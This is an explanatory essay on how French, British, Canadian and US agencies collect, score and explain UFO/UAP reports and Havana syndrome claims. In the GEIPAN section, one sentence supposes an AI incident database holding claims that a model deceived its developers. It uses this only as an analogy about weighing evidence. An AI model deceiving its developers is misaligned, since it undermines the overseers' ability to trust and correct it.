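GEIPAN's *Case search* lets anyone look up the anonymized cases by place and date. Someone reported a sighting at Brienne-sur-Aisne, in the Ardennes, on October 31, 2025, and by December 12 the entry showed that GEIPAN had identified the cause.

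### Two scores, four categories

To score how strange a case is, GEIPAN's staff list the known phenomena that could explain the whole account, including tricks of perception and memory, and estimate how probable each one is. The strangeness of the case, *E*, depends on the probability *p* of the best explanation:

*E* = 1 − *p*.

The first score, strangeness, is 0.05 if there is a 95% chance that the witness saw Venus. If the score is above 0.5, GEIPAN considers that it has no explanation for the sighting. The second score, consistency, is the amount of information multiplied by its reliability. Extra witnesses, precise answers and photographs increase the amount. Investigators judge reliability by considering whether the account is coherent and whether the witnesses know one another.

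A case goes into category A if the explanation is almost proved and B if it is probable. It goes into D if its strangeness is above 0.5 and the evidence is good enough to rely on. It goes into C if there is too little reliable information to put it in A, B or D. GEIPAN has published both scores for old D cases that it re-examined, including these four.

| Sighting | Cause found | Strangeness | Consistency | New category |
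|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soultz-sous-Forêts, April 1980 | Venus | 0.05 | 0.50 | A |
| Estaing, July 1989 | Mylar balloon | 0.45 | 0.60 | B |
| Road north of Montpellier, June 1998 | None | 1.00 | 0.10 | C |
| Ecquevilly, November 1993 | None | 0.70 | 0.75 | D |

The Montpellier case has the highest possible strangeness, but it went into C because hardly any evidence supports it. GEIPAN also needs better evidence to explain a stranger case. It split a 1998 case from Mende, in southern France, into two accounts, each with a consistency of 0.25. That was enough to identify an airplane in one account, which had a strangeness of only 0.05, but not enough to explain the other, which had a strangeness of 0.50 and went into C.

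The Estaing case, at a mountain lake in the Pyrenees, moved from D to B, "probably identified", although GEIPAN gave the balloon explanation only a 55% chance of being right. Nine of the 60 re-examined cases now in B have explanations with a probability of 60% or less. A total of "solved" cases that combines A and B therefore includes some whose explanations are only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

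Other scales combine the two judgments. Schulze-Makuch and Reichhardt (2025), in *Toward a Reliability Scale for Assessing Reports of Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena (UAP)*, proposed ranking sightings from 0 to 10 by the quality of the evidence and how well anyone has examined it. A sighting falls to 0 once someone explains it beyond reasonable doubt. The scale helps researchers see which open cases deserve attention, but it gives a solved case with excellent radar data the same score as a solved case with one hurried witness. An AI incident database that recorded only the type of harm would have a similar problem, because it could not separate a well-documented claim that a model deceived its developers from an equally startling but unsupported one.

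### The numbers, and the old cases

CNES's percentages for the four categories date from January 2024, when GEIPAN had published 3,037 cases. By April 22, 2025, GEIPAN had published 3,208 cases, but the counts for its four categories add up to 3,207.

| Category | January 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| A, identified | 746 (24.6%) | 860 (26.8%) |
| B, probably identified | 1,206 (39.7%) | 1,245 (38.8%) |
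| C, too little information | 985 (32.4%) | 1,000 (31.2%) |
| D, unexplained after investigation | 100 (3.3%) | 102 (3.2%) |

Category A accounts for two thirds of the increase. New sightings are probably easier to solve than old ones because investigators now have online tools, but some of the increase may come from old cases that changed category. GEIPAN's subcategory for unexplained cases with strong evidence, D2, was empty in February 2025.

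These shares are hard to compare with those of other countries, partly because they leave out the easy requests that GEIPAN answers at once. According to Schulze-Makuch and Reichhardt, only 2% of the Pentagon office's cases remained unexplained by August 2025, but 57% lacked enough data to investigate. Many of the Pentagon's reports come from the military, while GEIPAN can usually telephone the witness.

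GEIPAN's list of re-examined D cases has 155 entries, some of which are parts of a single old case. GEIPAN moved 43 to A, 60 to B and 48 to C, and left four in D. Venus, the Moon and laser spotlights each explained about a dozen. Most of the laser cases date from the 1990s, and GEIPAN says it learned to recognize such lights from cases with proven causes.

The results are almost the same as for the whole collection, with about 66% identified, 31% lacking data and 3% unexplained. The original D label seems to have depended more on the limits of the first investigation than on anything unusual about the sighting. But GEIPAN may have started with the cases that looked easiest to solve, so the remaining D cases could be harder.

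GEIPAN's rules provide for reopening C and D cases when new information arrives, much as the Pentagon's office can with its "active archive", but make no such provision for A and B cases. If GEIPAN wrongly identified a drone as a planet in 2015, nobody is likely to look again. Re-examining a random sample of identified cases would show how often such mistakes happen.

### Why Britain closed its UFO desk

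The British government was never very enthusiastic about investigating UFO sightings. *Research Guide*, David Clarke's introduction to the official files, describes a secret working party that concluded in 1951 that every sighting had an ordinary explanation and advised against further investigation without material evidence. The Air Ministry resumed investigating the next year, after aircrew reported a silver object over an airfield in Yorkshire. In 1958 an official described the approach to public inquiries as "politely unhelpful". From 1973 witnesses received only an acknowledgment, and officials removed the question "Is a reply requested?" from the reporting form.

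The Ministry of Defence collected more than 12,000 reports between 1959 and 2009, but Clarke writes that it never studied them systematically. Until 1967 the ministry destroyed reports after five years. A defense intelligence branch did complete a four-volume study, code-named Condign, in 2000. The study found that unidentified phenomena certainly existed but posed no threat, and the branch then stopped receiving reports.

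On November 11, 2009, an official at Royal Air Force headquarters recommended closing Britain's UFO desk. According to the summary of the briefing in the National Archives' *Highlights Guide*, published with the last files, no sighting in more than 50 years had revealed a military threat or any sign of extraterrestrials, and investigating sightings took air defense specialists away from their main work. Reports had averaged 150 a year from 2000 to 2007, then rose to 208 in 2008 and 643 in the first eleven months of 2009. A single official handled them all, along with 97 freedom of information requests that year.

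These were good reasons for a defense ministry. Much of the increase came from a craze for Chinese lanterns, small paper balloons lit by a flame, and hundreds of lantern reports would not help anyone detect a foreign aircraft. The desk did not investigate reports very deeply anyway. In June 2008 soldiers in Shropshire filmed 13 lights over their barracks, and a local hotel landlord told a broadcaster they were lanterns from a wedding. The desk officer wrote "I think we have our answer" and closed the case. The landlord was probably right, but GEIPAN would have had to record how probable the explanation was and how good the evidence was.

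But the ministry went further than its reasons required. It stopped investigating reports from every source, including those it considered more reliable, when it could have kept a channel for pilots and radar operators. Its officials, like the witnesses, also feared how the subject would look. They decided not to approach other governments formally about the closure, because the correspondence would eventually become public and UFO enthusiasts might take it as proof of a conspiracy. The ministry therefore closed the desk without formally consulting France, which had 32 years of experience with a civilian office.

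In December 2009 the ministry shut its telephone hotline and email address for sightings. The next month, the last desk officer wrote to the Home Office to cancel the instructions telling police forces to forward reports. Another letter asked aviation officials to stop forwarding reports and not to let the public believe that anyone would investigate. People could still report sightings to local authorities or private UFO groups, but the ministry's published lists of sightings end in 2009.

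Aviation hazards could also be reported to the UK Airprox Board, which examines near-collisions. While the UFO desk was still open, the board investigated a report from a police helicopter crew of nearly hitting an unidentified aircraft over Birmingham. It considered a model aircraft and a clandestine flight but could not explain the incident. A specialist safety body can handle such a case without a UFO desk if the crew describes the incident as a near-collision and is willing to report it.

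### Canada's verdict

Canada had closed its own office long before. Its National Research Council collected UFO reports from 1967 to 1995. CP24's *Canada's top scientist releases new UFO report* (2025) recounts that the government's chief science advisor, Mona Nemer, began a review of public reporting in 2022. The review examined what happened to people who tried to report a sighting, but did not investigate the sightings themselves.

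UFO reports in Canada usually led to little action. The national police force could not count the reports it received, because officers might record a call as a "suspicious vehicle" and nobody could find it again. The Canadian Space Agency told callers that it did not handle UFO reports. Transport Canada logged reports from pilots but followed up only if safety was at risk. A volunteer group counted 570 sightings in 2023 but had no access to the files of another group, which had investigated 321. The same sighting could appear in both collections, so nobody could work out a reliable total.

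The office also commissioned a survey of 1,008 Canadians in 2024. It found that 27% had seen something in the sky that they could not identify, but only 10% of those people had reported it. 40% of respondents did not know whom they would contact. Publishing an address would therefore reduce some of the underreporting, and it is easier than changing attitudes. Like the figures for pilots, the survey does not show how many of the unreported sightings mattered.

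The report's best evidence on stigma comes from a survey of 1,460 professors at American research universities. Of these, 53% thought that research on UAP would endanger their tenure or promotion, but only 7% had a negative opinion of such research. Professors may have been reluctant to admit contempt for colleagues' work, and a few hostile people on a promotion committee can seriously hurt a candidate's chances. Even so, the professors seem to have overestimated how much their colleagues disapproved. An institution might reduce such fear by stating openly that it welcomes reports.

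The Office of the Chief Science Advisor of Canada largely favored the French approach. It recommended that a trusted scientific body, perhaps the Canadian Space Agency, collect testimony, investigate cases and publish the results, and it called GEIPAN an example worth considering. It also wanted Transport Canada to encourage pilots, cabin crews and air traffic controllers to report without fear of stigma, and to send pilots explanations of what they had seen, whereas Britain had stopped promising replies 52 years earlier.

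### Does openness build trust?

The Canadian office expected a public service to reduce conspiracy theories. It relied partly on general research suggesting that accurate information works better before a false story spreads than after. It also cited signs that UFO conspiracy theories were declining in France and were less common there than in other countries. It conceded that this was hard to attribute directly to GEIPAN's investigations.

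That concession matters because France differs from its neighbors in many ways that could affect what people believe about UFOs. To credit GEIPAN with a difference in belief, researchers would need to run the same survey in France and in a similar country without such an office, ideally starting before 1977. Britain is a poor comparison because it published its UFO files too. By Clarke's count, the ministry and the archives had put 227 files online by 2017, about 52,000 pages.

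Neither country convinced its most suspicious citizens. One person wrote to the British ministry that the released papers were "a cover-story", and people still tell GEIPAN's staff that the government set up their office to hide the truth. 20 Minutes' *Rencontre du troisième type pour les députés, avec les spécialistes des ovnis* (2026) reported that in June 2026 politicians and experts at the French National Assembly called for a scientific approach to unexplained phenomena, although France had created an office for that purpose 49 years earlier.

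The benefits for the records themselves are easier to demonstrate. GEIPAN could correct its old D cases because it had kept the files, while Britain could not do the same with most of its early reports because it had destroyed them. The published scores also show readers that the Estaing balloon was a borderline case. But publishing the scores doesn't establish that they are accurate, since they rest on investigators' estimates. GEIPAN could test them by having two teams score the same case separately, or by having investigators score reports that it already knew were caused by rocket debris.

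It is also unclear whether such an office brings in more witnesses, but Canada is well placed to find out. Its report recommended regular surveys to measure the effect of a new service, and the 10% reporting rate from 2024 would serve as a baseline. If the government opened the service in some provinces a year before the others, the later provinces would serve as a comparison group, which France never had.

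## The Pentagon's UAP office since 2022

Half a century after closing Blue Book, the United States again set up a permanent office for UFO reports. France had given this work to its space agency, but the United States gave it to the military because Congress feared that some of the objects were foreign drones or other new weapons. In June 2021, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US spy agencies, had already published an assessment of 144 reports from the previous 17 years, only one of which it could explain.

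ODNI's *2022 Annual Report on Unidentified Aerial Phenomena* reprints the law that created the new office, AARO. Congress told AARO to standardize how the military and the spy agencies collect and analyze reports, to keep the reports in one place, and to look for links to foreign governments. AARO opened on July 20, 2022, and replaced a smaller task force.

### Who can report

Military crews report through their own commands. In May 2023 the Pentagon's Joint Staff ordered every command and service to pass on reports of UAP incidents within 96 hours, according to AARO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Consolidated Annual Report on Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena*. Civilian pilots report to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which now forwards their reports to AARO every week. Since October 31, 2023, current and former government employees, service members and contractors who claim to know of a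 secret UAP program have been able to use a form on AARO's website.

The public still has no form for reporting to the office. Perez (2023) noted in *Seen UFOs as a government worker?* that when the insider form opened, the office was still working out how the public could report. A year later AARO's director, Jon Kosloski, hoped to have a public form running by mid-2025. In November 2026 Senator Gillibrand told Laslo that it should open soon, after "two delays, massive delays".

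### Less stigma or more channels?

AARO and its predecessor held 144 reports in March 2021, 510 by August 2022 and 1,870 by May 2025. By February 2026 the total had passed 2,000, a Pentagon spokesperson said in DefenseScoop's *Hegseth doubles-down on Trump's UAP disclosure promise as AARO's caseload exceeds 2,000* (2026). This growth does not prove that witnesses had stopped fearing ridicule.

The early figures give that idea some support. Of the 366 reports added by August 2022, 119 were late reports of events from before March 2021. The other 247 arrived over 17 months, or about 15 a month. Even counting the late reports, the previous 17 years averaged little more than one a month. Most of the new reports came from Navy and Air Force aviators. ODNI attributed the increase partly to reduced stigma and partly to a better understanding that the objects might be hazards or foreign spy platforms,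 but did not estimate how much each contributed. The two are hard to separate, because a pilot who is ordered to report no longer has to volunteer a strange story.

The next jump had a simpler cause, a backlog of FAA reports. AARO received 757 reports in the 13 months to June 2024, and 392 of them were the FAA's entire log since June 2021. Civilian pilots had already made those reports, but AARO had not seen them. AARO fairly credited the regular deliveries that followed to its work with partner agencies, but the increase did not come from people becoming more willing to report.

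Excluding the FAA's log, AARO received 365 reports in that period, about 28 a month. In the following year it received 319, about a fifth of them from the FAA, which leaves roughly 250 from other sources, or 21 a month. The FAA's reports fell from an average of about 11 a month over the three years of the log to fewer than six. Any further decline in stigma did not lead to more reports.

The drop doesn't show that stigma had returned either. Pilots may have learned to recognize satellites, or there may have been fewer odd things to see. AARO could find out with regular surveys of air crews, like the surveys Canada's science advisor recommended.

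### The fiscal 2025 caseload

In July 2026, AARO published an account of its 319 reports from June 2024 to May 2025. Besides the 114 resolved cases, its analysts recommended closing three more that they had provisionally identified as satellites. They also merged two pairs of reports, which accounts for the last two in the total.

| Outcome | Fiscal 2024 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved or recommended for closure | 292 (38.6%) | 117 (36.7%) |
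| Selected for further analysis | 21 (2.8%) | 9 (2.8%) |
| Active archive | 444 (58.7%) | 191 (59.9%) |
| Merged with another report | none listed | 2 (0.6%) |
| Total | 757 | 319 |

The proportions barely changed, although the mix of sources did. The 2.8% that AARO selected for further analysis is close to GEIPAN's 3% of unexplained cases, but GEIPAN has finished investigating its cases and AARO has not. In one report still under investigation, Navy units off Virginia described about 100 objects in the air and two craft on the water that were probably uncrewed.

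AARO also searches its active archive for patterns by place and time. By February 2026 the archive contained about 1,000 reports, roughly half of the office's total. Many came from military crews with expensive sensors. Of 57 reports from US forces in the Middle East in fiscal 2024, AARO resolved 13, tentatively identified two as satellites and archived the other 42.

Civilian pilots can often provide only a description, but their reports were easier to resolve because many were of satellites, whose positions are on record. In fiscal 2025 AARO identified about three in five of the FAA's reports as satellites, while it resolved fewer than a third of the reports from everyone else. In one case from the previous year, a commercial pilot reported flashing white lights without giving an altitude or speed. AARO matched them to a group of Starlink internet satellites launched from Florida about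 an hour earlier.

AARO doesn't count every intruder as a UAP. In fiscal 2025, nuclear regulators reported 50 drone incidents to AARO near nuclear and launch sites, up from 18 the year before. It left all 50 out of its headline figure of 319 because the regulators already knew the objects were drones. That is reasonable, but it means the figure doesn't show how often something flies over a nuclear plant.

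AARO's reports also lack anything like GEIPAN's scores for strangeness and evidence. Kosloski described three of the office's most puzzling cases in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the Activities of the All-Domain Anomaly Resolution Office* (2024). In one, a law enforcement officer in the West drove toward an orange light and saw a black object about the size of a car tilt upward and shoot silently into the sky. AARO found the case worth further analysis because of the object's size and acceleration. The report comes from one witness, with no instrument data, so GEIPAN would probably have scored it as very strange but poorly supported and filed it under insufficient data.

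### One tool and 238 satellites

An observer sees a satellite flare only when the sun, the satellite and the observer are at certain angles to one another. AARO's new software models this geometry, so analysts can check whether a satellite would have flared at the time and place of a reported sighting.

Of the 238 reports identified this way in fiscal 2025, 44 were new. The other 194 or so must have been among the 256 older cases that the office resolved that year. This seems like a strong reason to keep unresolved reports on file, since each of those older ones arrived before the tool that explained it.

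The numbers are weaker evidence than they seem, because analysts may have used the new tool to confirm many explanations they already favored. At the end of fiscal 2024, AARO had a queue of older cases that analysts had already explained and that needed only a final review. Its report gave the size of the queue as 174 in one passage and 243 in another. Those cases probably make up most of the 256, which would leave between 13 and 82 from elsewhere, including the archive.

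Even 13 cases would justify keeping the files, because storing a report costs very little and analysts cannot re-examine a deleted one with newer software. Another reason, which does not depend on the totals, is that analysts can compare reports with one another. Kosloski told the Senate Armed Services Committee about several sightings of lights in the sky that could not be explained from any single report. Analysts compared the sightings and concluded that the witnesses had all seen Starlink satellites.

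### The insider channel

The form for insiders collects claims about government programs, so AARO counts those claims separately from the 319 sightings. Between June 2024 and May 2025, 262 people used the form. AARO judged the claims from 255 of them out of scope and asked seven people for interviews.

A report can be out of scope and still be true. The office gives priority to current or former government employees, contractors and service members who claim firsthand knowledge of a program, and the law protects only disclosures from people who qualify. Some of the 255 rejected contacts may have been members of the public who had seen a light and had no other form to use. AARO has not published its reasons for turning people away, so outsiders can't tell how many had no connection with the government and how many had worked near a secret program but knew of it only secondhand. An independent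 check of a sample would help distinguish these groups.

By law, people who qualify to report to AARO can give it UAP information at any level of secrecy, including information from special access programs, which are secret programs open only to approved people. Nondisclosure agreements generally don't apply to these reports. Many internal complaint systems fail because the person with the evidence can't legally show it to the investigator, and AARO's rules solve that problem.

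It doesn't allow AARO to publish what it learns. The office has to ask the agency that classified a record to release it. Kosloski explained that photographs of balloons can be classified because they would reveal which aircraft or sensor took them. Secrecy also limits what a witness hears back. He told the senators that AARO had no good way of giving feedback to the pilots who reported to it. A pilot could risk their career by reporting and never learn whether anyone had read the report. He said a planned case management system would tell pilots only as much as the classification of each case allowed.

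### NASA's panel and the engineers' proposals

NASA, the civilian space agency, set up a panel of 16 people in June 2022 to advise on what data would help explain future sightings. The astrophysicist David Spergel led the panel, which did not review old cases. Taylor (2023) reported that the panel called an extraterrestrial origin a "hypothesis of last resort".

NASA's *Unidentified Anomalous Phenomena Independent Study Team Report* (2023) attributed much of the difficulty in explaining sightings to poor data. Most recordings came from instruments installed for other purposes and not calibrated for studying UAP. The recordings often lacked metadata, such as the time, location and sensor settings. A drone over South Asia, for example, filmed an object that seemed to leave a strange wake. AARO concluded that it was probably a commercial aircraft and that video compression had created the wake.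 The panel suggested a phone app that would record images and sensor data from several witnesses at once.

It also found that civilians had no standard way to report UAP sightings. To address this, it proposed making better use of the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a confidential service NASA runs for the FAA. The system already receives about 100,000 reports a year from pilots and other aviation staff.

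The panel hoped that NASA's good name would reduce stigma, but its own members faced it. At the panel's public hearing in May 2023, NASA official Daniel Evans said that several members had suffered online abuse for taking part and that a NASA security team was dealing with it, according to Universe Today's *UFO Panelists Say NASA Needs Better Data*. Sean Kirkpatrick, who then led AARO, told the same hearing, "The stigma exists inside the leadership in all our buildings." If astrophysicists with NASA's backing faced abuse for joining a committee, airline pilots have some reason to hesitate before reporting a sighting.

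*Addressing the Unknown* (Burstein, Jaeger and colleagues, 2025) explains what pilots could lose by reporting UAP. It was written by members of an American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics committee, including Ryan Graves. Pilots need a medical certificate to fly, and they can lose it over a history of hallucinations or certain mental conditions. Without guidance from aviation doctors, a pilot who has seen something bizarre may wonder whether an honest description will count as a symptom. The paper also describes the Japan Air Lines pilot who reported "two small ships and a mother ship" in 1986, talked to the media, and then spent an extended period in an office job.

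They proposed sorting reports by danger. An observation is something distant that poses no immediate risk, a hazard could foreseeably force a change to a flight, and an incident puts the aircraft in clear and immediate danger. Crews would report all three. Pilots would not have to decide what the object was, and a safety office could act on a near-collision before anyone had identified the other object. The system would also bring in many more reports of harmless lights, and they acknowledged that handling these would cost money.

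Like NASA's panel, they wanted pilots to use the aviation safety system. The FAA's instructions at the time sent people to private groups such as the National UFO Reporting Center, with no arrangement for passing the information back to the FAA. But the safety system had no category for UAP, and it removed dates and times from reports to protect the people who made them. Analysts need those details to check whether a sighting was a satellite. They suggested letting pilots choose to include the date, the time and their contact details. This would help analysts identify what pilots saw, but a date and a flight path can be enough for an airline to identify the crew, so the pilots with the most to fear would probably leave those details out.

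### Grusch and the historical review

AARO has struggled most with people who believe the government already has the answer. In July 2023 David Grusch, a former Air Force intelligence officer who had worked with the earlier task force, testified under oath to a House subcommittee. He said the United States had for decades run a secret program to recover crashed craft of non-human origin and copy their technology. He had not seen the craft himself and was relying on interviews with more than 40 people over four years. He said officials had refused him access to the program and retaliated against him. He had given details to an inspector general but said he could not discuss them in public.

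Vincent notes that Congress had already told AARO to review the government's involvement with UAP since 1945. The office published the first volume in March 2024. AARO found no evidence that any official investigation had confirmed an extraterrestrial craft, or that the government or any company was copying alien technology. It attributed the claims largely to a group of people repeating one another's accounts, and said some had also mistaken real secret programs for alien ones.

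Several people told AARO that Kona Blue was a secret compartment in the Department of Homeland Security that hid the recovery of "non-human biologics". AARO found that someone had proposed a secret program with that name, but the government had never approved it. The office then published the documents. An insider could have truthfully reported hearing the name and still been wrong about the rest.

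Critics had reasonable objections. AARO belongs to the department that Grusch accused. At the Senate hearing in November 2024, Gillibrand said that the review was written without access to any firsthand accounts, and people who claimed firsthand knowledge had reportedly been reluctant to deal with AARO. Kosloski replied that the office was contacting people who had "maybe felt uncomfortable" and that some were willing to come back. Gillibrand also read the review as showing that about half of the cases in almost every decade were unresolved. That is close to Blue Book's 1966 figure if cases with insufficient data count as unresolved, but a far smaller share had good evidence and no explanation.

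The Pentagon withheld facts about the Air Force's fake alien program from a review meant to settle the matter, even though those facts would have strengthened its own argument.

On the evidence now public, AARO has the better case. Grusch's account was secondhand, and nobody has publicly produced a craft, a document or a sample that supports it. But the lack of evidence would count for more if the people who claim to have some had been willing to talk to AARO. Westrum found that the early debates about meteorites made the same mistake of reading too much into witnesses' silence.

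AARO also weakened its position by reporting late. The law required annual reports to Congress, and The Black Vault (2026), a website that publishes government records, pointed out that the fiscal 2025 report was several months late. It came out more than a year after the last events it covered. Jordan Flowers of the Disclosure Foundation, a nonprofit that supports UAP whistleblowers, told DefenseScoop in February 2026 that the overdue reports had not "earned the public's trust". The annual report contained nothing alarming when it appeared, but the delay had given people more time to suspect that it would.

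In September 2026 the Pentagon tried again to reassure insiders by waiving the civil and administrative penalties in their secrecy agreements if they spoke to representatives of PURSUE, President Trump's program for releasing UAP files. Officials acknowledged that people had feared legal liability and the loss of their security clearances (Vincent 2026, *Pentagon offers new 'targeted legal relief' for UAP whistleblowers*). But Congress had already lifted nondisclosure agreements for anyone who spoke to AARO, so the legal right to talk had evidently not been enough. The new offer also had a gap, because the Pentagon did not identify the representatives or answer Vincent's questions about the waiver.

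### The 2026 files

PURSUE published its first files on May 8, 2026, and its eighth batch, of 40 documents and three videos, on November 20. *Pentagon UAP files part 8* (Anderson, 2026) notes that none of the eight batches shows that alien craft have visited Earth. When the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced the first batch, it said that past administrations had tried to "discredit or dissuade" the public and that people could now make up their own minds. It added that analysts had not yet tried to explain many of the files.

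This gave critics much of what they had asked for and let outside scientists study military recordings. Kosloski had told senators in 2024 that "talking to a scientist without data is going to be rather disappointing," and that AARO's work with universities was weak because so much of its data was secret.

The scientists soon found that the most useful data were still missing. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2026), in *Limits on Kinematic Inference from the PURSUE Airborne Sensor Videos*, went through 112 videos to see whether anyone could work out how fast the objects were moving. A video shows only how quickly an object crosses the picture. If the camera's field of view is known, that gives ω, the rate at which the line of sight turns. An object at distance *R* must then be moving, relative to the aircraft, at a speed of at least

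*v* = ω*R*.

To find the object's actual speed, an analyst also needs its direction of travel and the aircraft's velocity. No video contained all of this, and none gave the distance. Only one, from the western United States in 1996, had markings that let the researchers calculate the object's angular speed (ω), which was 2.10 radians per second. Their measurements fit very different objects depending on the distance assumed.

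| Distance from the camera | Minimum speed relative to the aircraft | Apparent width |
|---|---|---|
| 10 meters | 47 mph | 12 centimeters |
| 100 meters | 470 mph | 1.2 meters |
| 1,000 meters | 4,700 mph | 12 meters |

The object in one video could be a small bird close to the camera or a large craft flying several times faster than sound. In another, a ship of roughly known length passed below the object, so the researchers could rule out a supersonic speed relative to the aircraft, but they could not identify the object. They concluded that they could neither demonstrate nor rule out extraordinary motion from the videos. Haqq-Misra told Hanks (2026), in *Scientists Just Analyzed More Than 100 UAP Videos*, that people who have not looked at the files may assume they contain more than they do.

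In an earlier case, AARO explained an object's apparent speed using the kind of display data that black boxes cover in the PURSUE videos. The Navy's 2015 "Go Fast" video seems to show an object racing just above the sea. From the angles and distance on the pilot's display, AARO calculated that the object was at about 13,000 feet and that the aircraft's own motion had made it look fast. AARO published the calculation so that anyone could check it.

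The Pentagon may have good military reasons for censoring the sensor display in its videos, since the display can reveal what the sensor is able to do. But releasing a censored video with a startling description encourages the public to draw conclusions without the information it needs. In September 2026 the Pentagon released a video from the Middle East along with the crew's report of six small spheres flying at an estimated 480 mph and changing direction together.

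The next month, Haqq-Misra, Kopparapu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Six objects reported at 480 mph in a declassified military infrared video* that the objects were probably a flock of birds. The team included Michael Shermer of the Skeptics Society and Abraham Loeb, a Harvard astronomer who has argued that alien technology may have reached the solar system. They measured each object's brightness frame by frame and found that it rose and fell between 7.1 and 7.9 times a second, a normal rate for wingbeats. Each object kept its own rhythm, so a flicker in the video could not be the cause. When the researchers added artificial dots of constant brightness and recompressed the footage, the dots hardly flickered.

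They then worked out the scale from an island visible in the opening seconds. The crew had apparently not measured the distance to the objects, so the speed was probably that of the point on the sea behind them. An almost motionless object at about three quarters of the aircraft's height would have seemed to cross the water at 665 mph, and would have been no more than about 30 centimeters wide.

AARO could have suggested the same explanation. Its fiscal 2024 report had noted that birds often appear in military video as flickering blobs because their wings flap. The outside team found similar rhythms in 27 objects in 12 other released videos, and those objects may also be birds. The team's explanation of the six spheres is still a hypothesis, but the researchers pointed out that the Pentagon could test it by releasing the sensor and aircraft data behind the black boxes.

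## The US government's handling of Havana syndrome reports

Starting in late 2016, American diplomats, intelligence officers and members of their families reported that something had injured them, whereas UFO witnesses usually reported something they had seen. Most of those reporting injuries worked for the government that was judging their reports, and many needed medical care long before anyone could say what had happened. The government calls these events anomalous health incidents, but they are commonly known as Havana syndrome, after the city where the first reports arose.

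### From one apartment to more than 1,500 reports

One night in December 2016, an official at the US embassy in Havana heard a strange sound in his apartment and felt "head-crushing pressure" and severe ear pain. In *‘Knife in the back’ Havana Syndrome victims dispute report dismissing their cases*, Gámez Torres (2023) reports that the sound stopped after he moved to another residence, but his symptoms continued. The following April, the CIA sent a doctor to investigate. Within hours of arriving, the doctor woke in his hotel room with severe pain in his right ear. Someone targeting Americans in Havana might well have picked him, but he also presumably knew which symptoms to watch for, so his case could fit either an attack or the effect of expectation.

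Some people did not connect their symptoms with Havana syndrome until someone else raised it. The New Yorker's *Are U.S. Officials Under Silent Attack?* (2021) describes a National Security Council official who lost his speech for about two hours. Doctors found nothing unusual in his blood and suspected a massive migraine. Several days later, a colleague called him about suspected cases. He didn't think his was one of them, because an attack on the White House grounds seemed outlandish, but without the call he might never have considered the possibility.

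In a September 2021 memo, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked staff across his department to report possible cases. The AP's Copp wrote in 2024 that the Pentagon's health care system had set up a registry where employees and their dependents could report incidents. By June 2026 the worldwide total of reported cases had passed 1,500, according to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*. A broad request like Austin's draws reports from injured people who would otherwise have kept quiet, but also from people with migraines and ear infections, since headaches, dizziness and ringing ears are common in any large workforce.

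The number of cases therefore depended on who counted them. Only 334 people had qualified for care in the military health system by January 2024, and a panel of scientists had already focused on an even narrower group.

### The official findings, 2022 to 2025

The US intelligence agencies set up that panel, the IC Experts Panel, to work out what could physically cause the symptoms. Its members read more than 1,000 classified documents and heard from patients, but did not consider whether a foreign government was responsible. They concentrated on cases with four "core characteristics":

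- a sudden sound or feeling of pressure, sometimes in only one ear;
- vertigo, loss of balance, ear pain or similar symptoms at nearly the same moment;
- a strong sense that the sensation came from a particular place or direction;
- no known medical or environmental condition that could have caused it.

The official whose doctors suspected a migraine might fail the fourth test, though he would still count as a report.

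In findings declassified in February 2022, the panel judged that pulsed electromagnetic energy, especially at radio frequencies, could plausibly explain the core cases, as could ultrasound from a close source. It judged that stress and suggestion alone could not explain those cases, though they might explain others. The panel could call an explanation plausible without showing that a device existed, as long as there was some credible evidence that a hidden device could produce the energy, that the energy could reach and enter a person, and that it could then cause the symptoms.

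The intelligence agencies investigated whether anyone had carried out an attack, looking for suspicious people near the sites, patterns among the patients, and any foreign weapon that could cause the symptoms. In the National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents* (March 2023), five agencies judged it "very unlikely" that a foreign adversary was responsible, and two judged it "unlikely" with low confidence. The agencies attributed the symptoms mainly to existing medical conditions, ordinary illnesses and environmental factors.

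In March 2024, researchers at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) published two studies in the medical journal JAMA. One compared brain scans of 81 patients with scans of 48 similar people who had reported no incident. The other compared clinical tests and blood markers from 86 patients with those from 30 such people. Copp wrote that five years of research had found no brain injuries or degeneration. The patients did have more fatigue, depression, post-traumatic stress and trouble with balance. NIH's director, Jay Bhattacharya, later said that researchers had not designed the studies to test whether an outside force had caused the symptoms, and that current technology might miss some effects on the brain.

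The sharpest criticism came from a House subcommittee that oversees the CIA. Its staff held 48 interviews and read more than 10,000 pages of records. The interim report, *Investigating the Intelligence Community's Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* (Crawford, 2024), accused the agencies of rushing to present a consensus and obstructing people who wanted to follow other leads. Rick Crawford, the subcommittee's chairman, was convinced that a foreign adversary had caused some of the cases.

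Outsiders can check very little of this, because Crawford left the detailed evidence for a classified report. Two of his public arguments are weak. He took the agencies' delays and redactions as a sign that "there must be something IC leadership has sought to prevent Congress from discovering". But the CIA once worked hard to hide its part in identifying an ordinary Morse code signal, so secrecy is poor evidence that an agency is hiding something important. He also argued that because intelligence staff are extensively vetted, medical, environmental or social factors alone could not explain their symptoms. Vetting is a reason to believe that staff reported their symptoms honestly, which the agencies had already accepted, but it doesn't make staff better at identifying the cause.

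The National Intelligence Council's *Updated Assessment of Anomalous Health Incidents, as of December 2024* (2025) reported that five agencies still thought foreign responsibility very unlikely, but two had changed their minds because of new reporting on foreign weapons research. One of the two now saw a "roughly even chance" that a foreign actor had used a new weapon to harm a small number of the people who reported symptoms. The other saw the same chance that someone had developed such a weapon, but thought it unlikely that anyone had used it in these cases. Both had low confidence in their judgments.

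### The reversal of 2026

In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the outgoing director of national intelligence, withdrew the 2023 and 2025 assessments. Her office wrote that they had left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis and relied on an ethically flawed medical study, as CNN's Lillis reported in *Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about ‘Havana Syndrome’*. These would be good reasons to redo the analysis, but they aren't evidence that a foreign government attacked anyone. Lillis wrote that it was unclear whether a new inquiry would follow.

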